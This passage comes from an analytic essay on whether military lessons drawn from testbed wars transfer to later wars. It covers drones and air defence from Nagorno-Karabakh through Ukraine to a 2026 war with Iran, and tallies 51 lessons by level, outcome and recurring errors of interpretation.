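Hiding still works against drones. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone branch reported hitting 437 soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

### Who was right in 2022

Drones mattered in Ukraine, as Nagorno-Karabakh had suggested they would, but the TB2, the drone that had inspired this lesson, lost its prominence. An army that bought TB2s in 2021 because of Nagorno-Karabakh was right about the importance of drones but mostly wrong about which aircraft to buy.

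Calcara and colleagues correctly explained why Azerbaijan's drones had succeeded and correctly predicted what would happen to large drones over Ukraine. Their broader claims also held up fairly well. Infantry still fights at close quarters in Ukraine, and neither side has won the war with drones. War Room (2025) makes a similar case, noting that Russia's drones reduced Ukraine's early advantage.

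Calcara and colleagues gave poor advice about small drones. Their theory treats being found as a disaster, which is true for an aircraft that takes months to replace. But as CNAS observed, drones need not survive if they are cheap and plentiful. In 2016 T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer whom Calcara and colleagues cite as an opponent, had already argued that small, smart and cheap weapons would replace expensive ones. He was too confident that they would replace the rest of an army, but he judged better which drones would matter.

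### The record for 2020

| Lesson | Level | Holder | Next war: Ukraine from 2022 | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones will be a major weapon | Family of technology | Rubin and many others | Drones probably cause most Russian losses | Transferred | Cheap, and both sides could make them in bulk |
| Armed drones like the TB2 will dominate the battlefield | Particular weapon | Oryx and other enthusiasts | Effective for some months, then mainly reconnaissance | Partly | Misread evidence from a weak air defence, then better Russian defences |
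| Drones have finished the tank | Family of technology | Some commentators | Drones destroy many tanks, but both armies still use them | Partly | The small drones that did the damage were not the ones observers had in mind |
| Large drones cannot beat organised air defences alone | Method of use | Calcara and colleagues, Kofman | Held once Russia organised its defences | Transferred | They compared several wars and looked for conditions |
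| States should be cautious about moving to cheap, small drones | Family of technology | Calcara and colleagues | Ukraine and Russia came to depend on them | Failed | Later change: FPV drones and mass production |
| Ground troops need their own defences against drones | Method of use | Hecht, CSIS | Held, against far more drones than in 2020 | Transferred | Clear evidence from Armenia's losses |

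## Ukraine and the 2026 Iran war

The war in Ukraine tested the lessons of Nagorno-Karabakh and soon became the testbed war that armies studied most closely. The first large test of its own lessons began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired thousands of cheap drones, as Russia had, and its opponents used up expensive missiles shooting at them. But American and Israeli aircraft also flew over much of Iran with few losses, which Russian aircraft had failed to do over Ukraine in four years.

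### Five lessons from Ukraine

Before the attack, analysts commonly drew five lessons from Ukraine. In a form that a later war could contradict, they are:

- Armies will use cheap guided drones by the thousand, and these will do serious damage.
- A defender who shoots them down with ordinary air-defence missiles will spend far more than the attacker.
- Ground-based missiles will keep crewed aircraft from flying freely over enemy territory.
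- The war will become slow attrition, along a fortified front where small drones do much of the killing.
- Both sides will use up their best missiles faster than factories can replace them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call the first of these "precise mass", which they define in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* as the use of large numbers of low-cost, increasingly autonomous weapons with accurate guidance. They consider it the primary lesson of Ukraine, and in the second week of the Iran war they argued that the new war had confirmed it.

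### The course of the war

The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. The United States and its partners fired 5,197 munitions in the first 96 hours, according to FPRI (2026), an American foreign policy institute. The attackers over Libya in 2011 used about 735 in the first three days. Iran replied with drones and missiles against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas.

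Gulf News' *Sanctions, strikes and mistrust keep the region trapped between diplomacy and escalation* dates the first ceasefire to 8 April, after 39 days of war. The United States and Iran signed a 60-day memorandum on 17 June, but the truce lasted little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). President Trump declared it over on 8 July, after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. By then, according to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026), a war over missiles and a nuclear programme had become an open-ended fight over the Strait of Hormuz. The United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports a week after Trump's declaration (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships* (2026)). The memorandum expired on 17 August with no permanent deal (Scripps News' *US-Iran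 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026)).

The war was still going on in early December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes stalled talks and strikes continuing at well below their March intensity. On 4 December Iran repeated that its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, while the US military said it had turned back or redirected 163 vessels under the blockade (CBS News' *Live Updates*). Any conclusion about the war's outcome is therefore provisional, but the evidence about weapons is firmer.

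### Shaheds over the Gulf

Iran's main drone was the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. In CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, Kateryna Bondar found that drones made up about 71 per cent of the attacks Gulf governments reported between 1 and 8 March. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. Iran launched 1,206 drones and missiles on 1 March, and between 190 and 392 a day for the rest of the week.

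By 30 March the Gulf states had reported attacks by almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). That is roughly 130 drones a day. Russia fired 55,000 at Ukraine in 2025, according to The National (2026), or about 150 a day. Iran therefore kept up nearly the Russian rate for a month, under heavy bombing and without a land border to launch across.

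Launches fell rapidly after the first four days, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, so the average understates the early rate. They probably fell both because bombing destroyed launchers and because Iran was saving weapons for a long war. On the weekend before 30 March, Iran carried out some of its heaviest missile attacks on the Gulf since the war began, which it could not have done with most of its launchers gone. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and one-way attack drones (Fox News).

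Some Gulf states claimed to have intercepted 80 to 90 per cent of what Iran fired. CSIS notes that this rate, "if true", would match Ukraine's best results. Drones that got through killed six American service members in one attack. Iran also damaged at least a dozen American and allied radars and satellite terminals, and destroyed or damaged aircraft on the ground. Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history*, write that the threat led the US to move command of the air campaign out of its centre in Qatar and to pull carriers, tankers and stealth fighters back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea.

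The United States used a cheap drone too. LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that American engineers reverse-engineered from the Shahed, and the Pentagon brought it into service in eighteen months. It costs about $35,000, against roughly $2.5 million for a new Tomahawk cruise missile, so one Tomahawk buys about seventy. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, called LUCAS "indispensable". The numbers suggest a smaller role. Bremer and Grieco mention a $30 million contract, which at $35,000 each pays for

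$30,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 860 drones.

The United States made more than 13,500 strikes. If it had fired all 860 LUCAS drones, one per strike, they would have accounted for about 6 per cent of the total.

### The price of a shot

The comparison that commentators quoted most often sets a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million against a Shahed at $35,000. Even if one Patriot always sufficed, the defender would pay

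$4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114 times

as much as the attacker. A Coyote, a smaller American interceptor, costs $125,000, which is still more than three times the price of the drone. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials say that more than 60 per cent succeed. At $3,000 and 60 per cent, the cost of each Shahed destroyed is

$3,000 ÷ 0.6 = $5,000,

or a seventh of the price of the Shahed. The lesson that defence costs more than attack is therefore true of a particular kind of defence. By 2026 Ukraine had largely escaped it.

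A $4 million missile may be worth its price if it saves a radar or a power station, but defenders are also limited by how many interceptors have been built, even if they can borrow the money to buy more. Boot reports in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days. Lockheed Martin built about 600 in 2025, so the defenders used nearly three years' output at that rate.

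It is less clear that cheap drones caused this. By 30 March, Iran had fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles at the Gulf, and Bloomberg counted at least 2,400 interceptors used to defend it. Crews commonly fire two interceptors at each ballistic missile, so the missiles alone could account for nearly all the interceptors used. Some crews did waste Patriots on drones, and *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, a RUSI paper by Macdonald Amoah, Morgan Bazilian and Jahara Matisek, mentions eight fired at a single one. Still, fighters, guns and jamming must have stopped a large share of the Shaheds. The drones tired the defenders and made the defence expensive, but ballistic missiles probably accounted for most of the Patriots fired.

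Amoah and his colleagues estimate the coalition's costs for 16 days at $26 billion, including at least $19 billion for interceptors. The defenders fired about 509,500 rounds from rapid-firing guns, and those rounds cost around $25 million in total.

### How far the stocks fell

Estimates of how many Patriots were fired differ in what they count. Boot's figure of 1,700 includes those fired by the Gulf states. CSIS estimated that American forces alone fired 1,060 to 1,430 in the 39-day campaign, from a pre-war stock of about 2,330. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports this estimate from a comment by IISS, a London defence institute. Ukraine's defence ministry said that the Gulf states had fired 800 Patriots in three days, more than the 600 Ukraine had fired in four years. It later admitted that this counted only certain advanced types (*$6m fireworks* (2026)).

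By late July, after the fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriots left, about a third of its prewar stock (Stars and Stripes (2026)). In November, Mark Cancian and Chris Park of CSIS estimated that about two-thirds of the prewar Patriots, half of the THAADs (interceptors that hit ballistic missiles at high altitude) and about a third of the Tomahawks were gone. They concluded that the United States had enough missiles to fight Iran again but that a war with China was a "great concern" (summarised in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026)).

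Forecasts made during the fighting predicted interceptor shortages too early. In the first days Horowitz and Kahn thought the Gulf states might run short within the week. In March Amoah and colleagues predicted that the United States would run out of THAAD interceptors in about a month and that Israel would use up its Arrow interceptors by the end of March. According to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, the United States still had around 250 THAADs in July, and its defence was largely successful. Iran was firing less by then, and the Americans had moved weapons from Asia and Europe. Boot wrote that the US Army had fired its entire stock of a new ballistic missile, the PrSM, but IISS thought the stock had fallen by about 45 per cent.

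CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) nevertheless cites a report that a shortage of interceptors persuaded Trump to call off a major attack in July. In April, CSIS had judged in *Last Rounds?* that the United States had enough missiles to continue the war in any plausible scenario, and that the risk lay in later wars. If the report about July is right, that judgment was too optimistic. A missile stock can limit a war long before it runs out, because commanders keep some missiles back for an enemy they fear more.

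### Cheap defences, a lesson drawn but not learned

Ukraine had shown for years how to stop Shahed drones cheaply, with guns, jammers, helicopters, acoustic sensors and interceptor drones. It built more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 and was delivering almost 950 a day that December. Hecht had already concluded from the war in Nagorno-Karabakh that armies needed their own defences against drones. The US Navy had also used $1.1 billion of munitions against cheap weapons that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, fired at ships in the Red Sea.

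Yet on the third day of the war Dara Massicot, a specialist on the Russian military, saw no sign that the Gulf states or the American forces there had copied Ukraine's low-cost defences (Feldstein and Massicot 2026, *What We Know About Drone Use in the Iran War*). Boot says the United States had fielded no such defences before the war. Gulf governments then asked Kyiv for help, and the first Ukrainian advisers arrived on 3 March. According to Amoah and colleagues, the advisers were "astonished" to see the defenders "firing thoughtlessly".

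The Pentagon had learned the offensive half of the lesson, since it copied the Shahed itself. The copy, LUCAS, needed a contract and gave the Americans a new way to hit distant targets, which they already did well. Defence against Shaheds needs interceptors, trained crews, sensors and software to link them, at dozens of sites belonging to several countries. Bondar stresses that hardware alone gives no real advantage. The RAF had made a similar choice after Spain, when it fitted armour plate to its fighters but would not rethink how its bombers flew.

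Money also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn put American spending on precise mass at less than 0.5 per cent of the defence budget, and manufacturers told Amoah and colleagues that they would not expand without funded orders.

### Air superiority returns

Eight months before the 2026 war, there was already evidence that modern air defences might not keep air forces out. In June 2025 Israel fought Iran for twelve days, announced air superiority on the fourth and lost no crewed aircraft. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* compares that campaign with the first two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

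Russia struck more than 75 per cent of Ukraine's air-defence sites within days of invading, and its aircraft flew up to 300 kilometres into the country. But many of its missiles hit places the Ukrainians had already left. Russian staffs drew up target lists only every 24 hours, which is too slow to catch a launcher on a truck, and they tended to assume that each strike had worked. Ground commanders then diverted aircraft to their own battles. By the ninth day Ukraine had restored much of its air-defence network.

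Israel had trained since 2007 against the Russian-made S-300, Iran's best air-defence system. Israeli agents smuggled drones and missiles into Iran and launched them at air defences from close by, and Israel's first strikes killed the commanders who would have directed the response. Unlike Ukraine, Iran did not disperse and move its launchers.

This fits Calcara and colleagues' account of hiding and finding. The Ukrainian war had shown that a mobile, well-run defence can defeat an air force that is poor at finding it. Observers who took this as a general truth about missiles and aircraft misread it, much as others misread the Israeli losses of October 1973. The June war was also an early sign that interceptor stocks could run low. JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) found that most of the more than 500 ballistic missiles Iran fired did no damage, but that the defence significantly depleted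 American and Israeli interceptor stocks.

In 2026 the Americans and Israelis won air superiority over large parts of southern and western Iran. That let the United States replace long-range missiles with cheaper short-range bombs, and by the third week it was hitting 300 to 500 targets a day. An air force that can fly close to its targets can drop cheap bombs in large numbers. Russia has been unable to do this over most of Ukraine, which is one reason it came to rely so heavily on drones.

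### Checking JINSA's figures

The most favourable account of the air campaign comes from JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel. JINSA says American forces flew 10,200 sorties and eliminated 82 per cent of Iran's air defences. It also says Iran shot down two crewed American aircraft in 38 days, whereas the United States lost 42 in 43 days against Iraq in 1991.

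The two totals need dividing by the flying done. In 1991 American aircraft flew most of the coalition's more than 100,000 sorties, so the loss rates are roughly:

| Campaign | Aircraft lost | Sorties | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 42 | About 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 2026, shot down by Iran | 2 | 10,200 | 0.02% |
| 2026, with three F-15Es that Kuwait shot down by mistake | 5 | 10,200 | 0.05% |

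The counts may not cover the same kinds of flight, so the rates are rough. They support JINSA's main point that Iran had little ability to hit aircraft in flight, but they show a much smaller improvement on 1991 than the comparison of 42 with two suggests. The mistake over Kuwait also belongs in any account of the drone war, because it happened on 1 March, when many Iranian weapons were in the air. In December the United States lost an F-16 near Hormuz, and its military initially assessed that another American aircraft was responsible.

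The 82 per cent is harder to judge because it is a percentage of an unknown total. It deserves the same caution as the Patriot's figures did in 1991. When CSIS compared the June 2025 campaign with Russia's, it could not establish how many medium-range systems Iran had.

JINSA also says that the defenders intercepted over 6,000 drones while "dozens, if not hundreds" struck important sites in Arab states. If the defenders stopped 80 to 90 per cent, as the Gulf states claimed, 6,000 interceptions imply that about 700 to 1,500 drones were not stopped. Many of those will have crashed or missed, but hundreds of hits are still more likely than dozens. JINSA's staff were less optimistic about interceptor stocks. They estimated in March that the Emirates and Kuwait had used about 75 per cent of their Patriot interceptors and Bahrain 87 per cent (The Jerusalem Post).

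### A long war without a front

By the end of the first month, the attackers had struck 13,000 targets but had not toppled the government or secured its enriched uranium. Six months after the first strikes, Ben Ari (2026) found that the nuclear question was unresolved and the Strait of Hormuz was still disrupted (*Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*). Many people had concluded from the 1991 Gulf War that precision weapons make wars short, and that belief again proved wrong.

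The Iran war was not much like the slow attrition in Ukraine. There were no trenches, and the United States had no army in Iran for FPV drones to attack. Seizing Iranian islands in the strait might have needed tens of thousands of ground troops, according to NPR's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026). The war wore both sides down through shipping, oil prices and missile stocks. Observers who expected a long war like the one in the Donbas were right only about its length. The Iran war did not show what FPV drones would do in another land war.

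Bremer and Grieco attribute the war's length to the difference between destruction and disruption. The Americans controlled the air above about 20,000 feet and could destroy almost anything they found. Iran used the air near the surface, where cheap drones and missiles made a strait 21 miles wide too dangerous for merchant ships. Stopping this disruption required keeping aircraft and defences nearby for weeks, but the American forces had moved back out of range.

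They wrote before the memorandum broke down, and later events have weakened part of their case. By early December the US military said it had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out through the strait, carrying 2 billion barrels of oil. That is about 100 days of normal flow, at roughly 20 million barrels a day. The escorts were expensive and tankers still came under attack, but the strait was no longer effectively closed.

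### Precise mass or ordinary airpower

Horowitz and Kahn expect precise mass to become as regular a feature of war as the machine gun or the tank. Boot goes further and suggests that crewed bombers, tanks and surface ships are becoming obsolete. By contrast, Steven Feldstein, a scholar of drone warfare, thought at the start of the war that conventional weapons looked dominant, but he expected drones to matter more if it dragged on. Alexander Yermakov, a Russian analyst, wrote in the newspaper Kommersant in August that traditional aviation was still more important than drones, but acknowledged that air bases had proved vulnerable to cheap Shaheds.

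These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different effects of the weapons. Crewed aircraft and conventional missiles destroyed far more military equipment than drones did, and Park notes that Iran's drones never threatened American air operations as a whole. There is a strong case that drones kept Iran, the weaker side, in the war, but Iran also had ballistic missiles, mines and explosive boats, and nobody has separated the effects of each weapon on shipping.

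Horowitz and Kahn's version holds up better than Boot's. They describe drones as substitutes for some weapons and complements to others, and ask the United States to buy far more of them. Boot's claim of anachronism repeats what commentators said about the tank and the attack aircraft in 1973, after a war in which the attacker's aircraft did much worse than those over Iran.

### Why the Iran war was not an independent test

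The wars in Ukraine and Iran shared weapons and experience, so they should not be counted as two independent lessons about drones. The Shahed over Dubai was the drone that Russia had fired at Kyiv since 2022, and four years of use in Ukraine had improved it. Wreckage found in the Emirates may have included a Geran-2, the Russian version, with a navigation system built to resist jamming and serial markings suggesting it came from a factory in Izhevsk. Massicot thinks Iran's tactics probably reflect learning shared with Russia. On the other side, the Americans flew a copy of the same drone, and the Gulf states hired Ukrainians.

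Suppose that a war full of cheap drones is three times as likely if precise mass is a general feature of modern war than if Ukraine is a special case. Starting from even odds, the war in Ukraine raises the probability of the first theory to 75 per cent. A second, unrelated war of the same kind would raise it to 90 per cent. But if Iran would have used its Shaheds under either theory, because Russia had already perfected them, the probability stays near 75 per cent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much treating a copied weapon as independent evidence can overstate the support for a lesson from an earlier war.

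The war in Ukraine is only one of at least three sources of Iran's approach. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, traces the approach to the 1991 Gulf War, which convinced Iran that it could not win a direct fight with the United States. Iran's allies had also gained experience with cheap weapons in Iraq and the Red Sea before 2026.

The results that differed from Ukraine are more useful to a forecaster. The attackers' air superiority could not have been copied from Ukraine, where neither side had it, and the Americans lacked cheap defences although they had watched Ukraine build them. The air result is not fully independent evidence either, because Israel had damaged Iran's defences in June 2025 and the attackers faced the same opponent again.

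### The record for Ukraine

| Lesson | Level | Holder | Next war: Iran, 2026 | Verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap one-way drones in mass will be a major weapon | Family of technology | Horowitz and Kahn, Iran, the Pentagon | Thousands of Shaheds; small numbers of LUCAS | Transferred | Same drone and shared tactics, so weak confirmation |
| Shooting drones down costs more than launching them | Effect on how wars go | Most analysts | True of Patriots, false of Ukrainian interceptors | Partly | Later change: cheap interceptor drones |
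| Defenders need cheap interceptors in large numbers | Method of use | Ukraine; Gulf states and the US only after the attack | Gulf states had to bring in Ukrainian advisers | Transferred | Missed lesson: little money, and new units to build |
| Ground-based missiles keep air forces out | Effect on how wars go | Many observers of Ukraine | Failed in June 2025 and again in 2026, except near the surface | Failed | Misread evidence: Russia was poor at finding mobile launchers |
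| War becomes slow attrition along a front | Effect on how wars go | Many observers of Ukraine | Nine months and no settlement, but no front | Partly | Different geography and aims |
| FPV drones do much of the killing on land | Particular weapon | Ukraine, Russia | No land campaign | Not tested | None to record |
| Key missiles run down faster than factories replace them | Effect on how wars go | CSIS and other institutes | About two-thirds of American Patriots gone by November | Transferred | Production had hardly grown |

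## What the seven cases show: recurring errors and conditions for transfer

Of the 51 lessons recorded for the seven testbed wars, 22 transferred, 10 transferred in part, 15 failed and 4 were never tested. The table lists them all in shortened form, with T for transferred, P for partly, F for failed and N for not tested. "Missed" marks a correct lesson that the forces concerned ignored.

| Testbed war | Family of technology | Particular weapon | Method of use | Effect on how wars go |
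|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lissa, 1866 | P: armour against gunfire | N: ships built to ram | F: attacking bows-on | F: ramming wins battles |
| Russia and Japan, 1904–05 | T: mines | T: long-range heavy guns; shells that burst early (missed). F: medium guns; torpedo as a minor weapon | T: spread-out infantry (missed); indirect heavy fire. P: cavalry charges. F: determined infantry against trenches | P: concentrated fleets decide wars |
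| Spain, 1936–39 | – | T: thicker tank armour; armour for fighters. F: 37 mm gun | T: tanks in a team (Germany); loose fighter pairs; better-supported columns (Italy, missed); no scattered tanks (Soviet Union, missed); massed tanks (United States, missed). F: bombers without escorts | F: bombing breaks morale; anti-tank guns favour the defender |
| Arab-Israeli War, 1973 | F: end of the tank; end of the attack aircraft | F: the air defences of 1973 | T: tanks with infantry and artillery. P: striking the enemy's rear | T: exposed forces die quickly. N: winning the first battle outnumbered |
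| Gulf War, 1991 | T: guided weapons. P: stealth. N: China and high-technology war | P: Patriot | – | T: new weapons punish unskilled armies. F: short, cheap wars |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | T: drones. P: end of the tank. F: caution about small drones | P: TB2 | T: large drones need help against air defences; troops need their own drone defences | – |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | T: one-way attack drones | N: FPV drones | T: cheap interceptors (missed) | T: missile stocks run down. P: defence costs more than attack; slow attrition. F: missiles keep air forces out |

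### Does the level of a lesson matter?

Lessons about a family of technology should probably hold more often than lessons about one weapon, and lessons about who wins or how long a war lasts should hold least often. A family can succeed even if one of its models fails, as drones did after the TB2 lost its prominence. The outcome of a war depends on much more than the weapons. The counts only partly support this ranking.

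| Level | T | P | F | N | Transferred, of those tested | The same without missed lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family of technology | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Particular weapon | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Method of use | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 11 of 16 (69%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Effect on how wars go | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 of 11 (27%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
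| All | 22 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 22 of 47 (47%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |

Lessons about how wars go transferred worst, as expected, but lessons about weapon families and individual weapons tied. Lessons about methods of use transferred best, and the expected order did not include them.

However, the list makes the methods look better than they were. Five of the eleven lessons that transferred are closely related, all about giving tanks or motorised troops proper numbers and support. If they count as one lesson, seven of twelve transferred. The six missed lessons are a bigger problem. Historians identify missed lessons only with hindsight, so all six count as transfers, and nobody has collected the ignored reports that were wrong. The last column leaves out these six, so it is closer to the situation of an officer at the time, who had to decide which of the lessons in circulation to believe.

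The figures in that column follow the expected order, at 40, 33 and 27 per cent, but changing one verdict could change that order. The Patriot is rated "partly" because the 1991 version did badly and later versions did well. A more generous judge would call that a transfer, which would raise weapons to 44 per cent, ahead of families.

As a rough check on chance, we can shuffle the verdicts at random among the 16 lessons about methods and the 11 about how wars go. The second group then gets three transfers or fewer about 4 per cent of the time. That figure rises to 19 per cent without the missed lessons, and it is 44 per cent for the comparison of families with effects. All these figures make the pattern look stronger than it is, because the shuffle treats lessons from the same war as independent.

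The causes of failure differ more clearly between levels. Lessons about technology (families and weapons) failed seven times, six of them at least partly because of a countermeasure or some other later change. In all five failures about how wars go, observers had misread the evidence.

The retired Australian general Mick Ryan supports the first half of this in *The military learning deficit in the West*, quoting the strategist Joseph Collins's remark that technology-inspired lessons from one war tend to have "a very short life". The second half seems to conflict with what William C. Fuller called the "antique" style of learning, in which modern officers still learn from the campaigns of Alexander or Napoleon. Overt Defense considers this style largely sound for pure strategy, though Julius Caesar has little to offer on electronic warfare. The two views are compatible, because a general can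 learn from Napoleon how to think about an enemy without learning how long the next war will last.

### How much a count of seven wars can bear

Of the 41 lessons in the last column, 16 transferred. If the lessons were independent, that result would be consistent with a true transfer rate between about 25 and 55 per cent. They are not independent, so the real range is wider. A reasonable starting estimate is that a lesson people currently believe has about a four in ten chance of transferring. The data don't justify a different estimate for each level, except perhaps a lower one for predictions about the course of a war.

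The selection of cases in the table also leaves out less dramatic successes, because people who write about testbed wars focus on weapons. Rehman mentions that doctors in Spain pioneered methods of blood transfusion and of sealing compound fractures in plaster. The US Army learned medical and engineering lessons from Manchuria that made it better at sustained offensives.

Whether a lesson holds up also depends on how broadly it is worded. "Drones will be a major weapon" is much less likely to fail than "the TB2 will dominate the battlefield." Ryan describes this as a paradox of military learning, because specific lessons seldom fit a new case and general ones may be too banal to help. Some of the success at the family level therefore comes from broad wording.

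### Six recurring errors

Prior beliefs distorted the lessons most. Observers notice what agrees with them and attribute the rest to local conditions. In the Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, the British soldier Paul Barnes quotes the historian Philip Towle's finding that each British observer in Manchuria tended to draw lessons that favoured his own beliefs and the interests of his regiment or corps. The clearest case came in 1907, when Britain gave its cavalry back the lance, two years after a war in which horsemen had mostly fought on foot. People can also keep such beliefs after the next war has contradicted them. J. F. C. Fuller, the tank theorist, still favoured all-tank formations when he died in 1966, although the Second World War had shown that tanks needed infantry and guns beside them. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, an essay on how organisations respond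 to unusual events, treats the content and strength of prior beliefs as the most important influence on what people learn.

Vivid events draw attention away from ordinary ones. The sinking of the Re d'Italia, for example, overshadowed the failed rammings of the same morning. A famous victory can also set a navy's idea of war. Japanese naval officers had grown up with their navy's victory at Tsushima. According to the Australian Naval Institute's *Tactics are for losers*, the Japanese navy planned for a quick, decisive victory over the United States and overlooked the strategic lessons of the First World War.

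One-sided wars make the winner's weapons look more effective than they are, and Kuwait in 1991 is the clearest example. The American army had trained to fight the Red Army but instead faced what the History News Network's *Why Do We Always Forget How to Wage Wars* calls a "rather less formidable opponent".

Even a careful observer can draw the wrong lesson when data are missing or come from people with a stake in the weapon. The people who hold the records of a weapon's performance often made it, bought it or won with it, and they selectively publish its successes. The US Army's wartime claims for the Patriot missile are the best-documented case.

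Many observers made no allowance for countermeasures. A weapon that succeeds in one war gives possible opponents a reason to study it, which shortens the time it stays effective. Syria kept the air defences that had worked in 1973 and lost nearly all its batteries in the Bekaa Valley in 1982.

The last error is to dismiss a war as peculiar. The observer finds a real difference between the foreign war and his own next one, and uses it to reject all the foreign war's lessons, including those the difference does not affect. The clearest example is Air Chief Marshal Dowding's argument in 1937 that Spain was no guide to bomber escorts because the distances there were short. Even American officers who believed in tanks argued that Spain, with its hills, vineyards and small villages, was no place to judge them. According to Ryan, Australia's 2024 defence strategy largely ignored the war in Ukraine,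 and the 2026 version only partly made up for it.

Avoiding some of these errors can lead to the opposite one, because someone who has learned to distrust vivid events and one-sided tests can easily dismiss the next foreign war as peculiar. Barnes notes that people have cited the same battles over Nagorno-Karabakh as proof that the tank is dead, that it works well in a combined-arms team, that drones have replaced crewed aircraft, and that fighting in cities now decides wars.

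### Sterling's five problems

Yang's review lists five recurring problems that Brent Sterling found in how the American armed forces studied foreign wars. These problems only partly overlap with the six errors.

| Sterling's problem | An example from his cases | Nearest of the six errors |
|---|---|---|
| Preexisting preferences | The US Navy took Tsushima as proof of Mahan's doctrine | Prior beliefs |
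| Failure to identify what happened | Several observers sent home contradictory reports, which buried the important lessons | Missing or interested data |
| Application of disputed lessons | Leaders used the Crimean War to justify masonry forts | None |
| Rejection or ignoring of lessons | The Army Air Corps took no notice of German close air support | Dismissal as peculiar, in part |
| Contradictory guidance | After 1973 the army could not settle whether tank units needed more fighting troops or more support | None |

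The masonry forts show a factor the six errors leave out, which is a leader's authority to turn a doubtful reading of a war into policy. Jefferson Davis had that authority as American secretary of war, and Sterling says such leaders build "artificial consensus". In 1855 Davis sent three officers to the Crimea, where commanders on both sides kept them waiting in neutral areas. Davis and some army leaders afterwards claimed that masonry fortifications had let the Russians repel the allied assaults, and used this to argue for building more. They paid less attention to how badly the allies had coordinated those assaults. In April 1862, during the American Civil War, rifled guns breached the brick walls of Fort Pulaski in Georgia within about thirty hours.

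That problem and contradictory guidance arise when somebody has to spend money on a lesson. Vivid events, one-sided tests and neglected countermeasures have no counterpart in Sterling's list, and they would mislead even a lone analyst with no budget. The lists differ because Sterling asked a different question, whether the American forces changed as a result of what they saw. An army could avoid all five of his problems, agree on a sound account of October 1973, reform accordingly and still find nine years later that the missiles no longer worked.

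An armed force can also ignore a lesson without dismissing the war as peculiar, by accepting the lesson and doing nothing about it. Ryan cites two recent attacks. In 2023 attackers hit a Russian A-50 radar aircraft on the ground near Minsk, some 200 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. In March 2026 Iran destroyed an American E-3, an aircraft with the same job, at a Saudi base about 700 kilometres from Iran. The E-3 was parked in the open, though few people in the US Air Force can have thought that its parked aircraft were safe from drones and missiles.

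Sterling sees no easy remedies, but he recommends that armed forces compile complete, objective histories of foreign wars and circulate them widely for criticism. This would help with missing data and disputed lessons but would do little about countermeasures, because even a complete history of a war cannot include what the losing side does afterward.

### Conditions that favoured transfer

Five conditions made transfer more likely. None guaranteed it, and some lessons transferred without them.

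Similar opponents and terrain helped the lesson about howitzers transfer. Japanese guns had broken modern forts at Port Arthur, and German guns broke similar ones at Liège. Syria in 1982 also fought a familiar opponent, near the old battlefield and with much the same missiles, but the similarity did not help because the Israelis knew those missiles at least as well as the Syrians did. Similarity between wars helps a lesson transfer only if the opponent has not studied the same lesson.

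Transfer also has to be judged lesson by lesson. Rehman points out that Taiwan is a mountainous, typhoon-prone island, so the trench war in eastern Ukraine offers few lessons for an invasion there. But Ukraine damaged Russia's Black Sea fleet with missiles, mines and uncrewed boats, and he thinks this experience applies fairly directly to congested waters such as the Taiwan Strait.

Lessons transferred more often when the next war came sooner, leaving less time for anything to change. For three of the testbed wars (Spain, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine), the next war came within two years or while the testbed war was still going on. Leaving out missed lessons, nine of the 19 tested lessons from these wars transferred (47 per cent), compared with seven of 22 (32 per cent) from the other four, where the gap was eight years or more. The German loose fighter formation and the 37 mm anti-tank gun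 both went almost straight from Spain into the Second World War, but the gun failed at Arras less than fourteen months after the Spanish war ended.

Calendar time may be the wrong measure of how outdated a lesson is. Ryan reports that Ukrainian drone units change their tactics every one to two weeks, while larger combined-arms methods change every two to three months. A report that takes six months to reach a staff college would therefore arrive 13 to 26 changes behind if it covered drone tactics, but only two or three behind if it covered combined arms.

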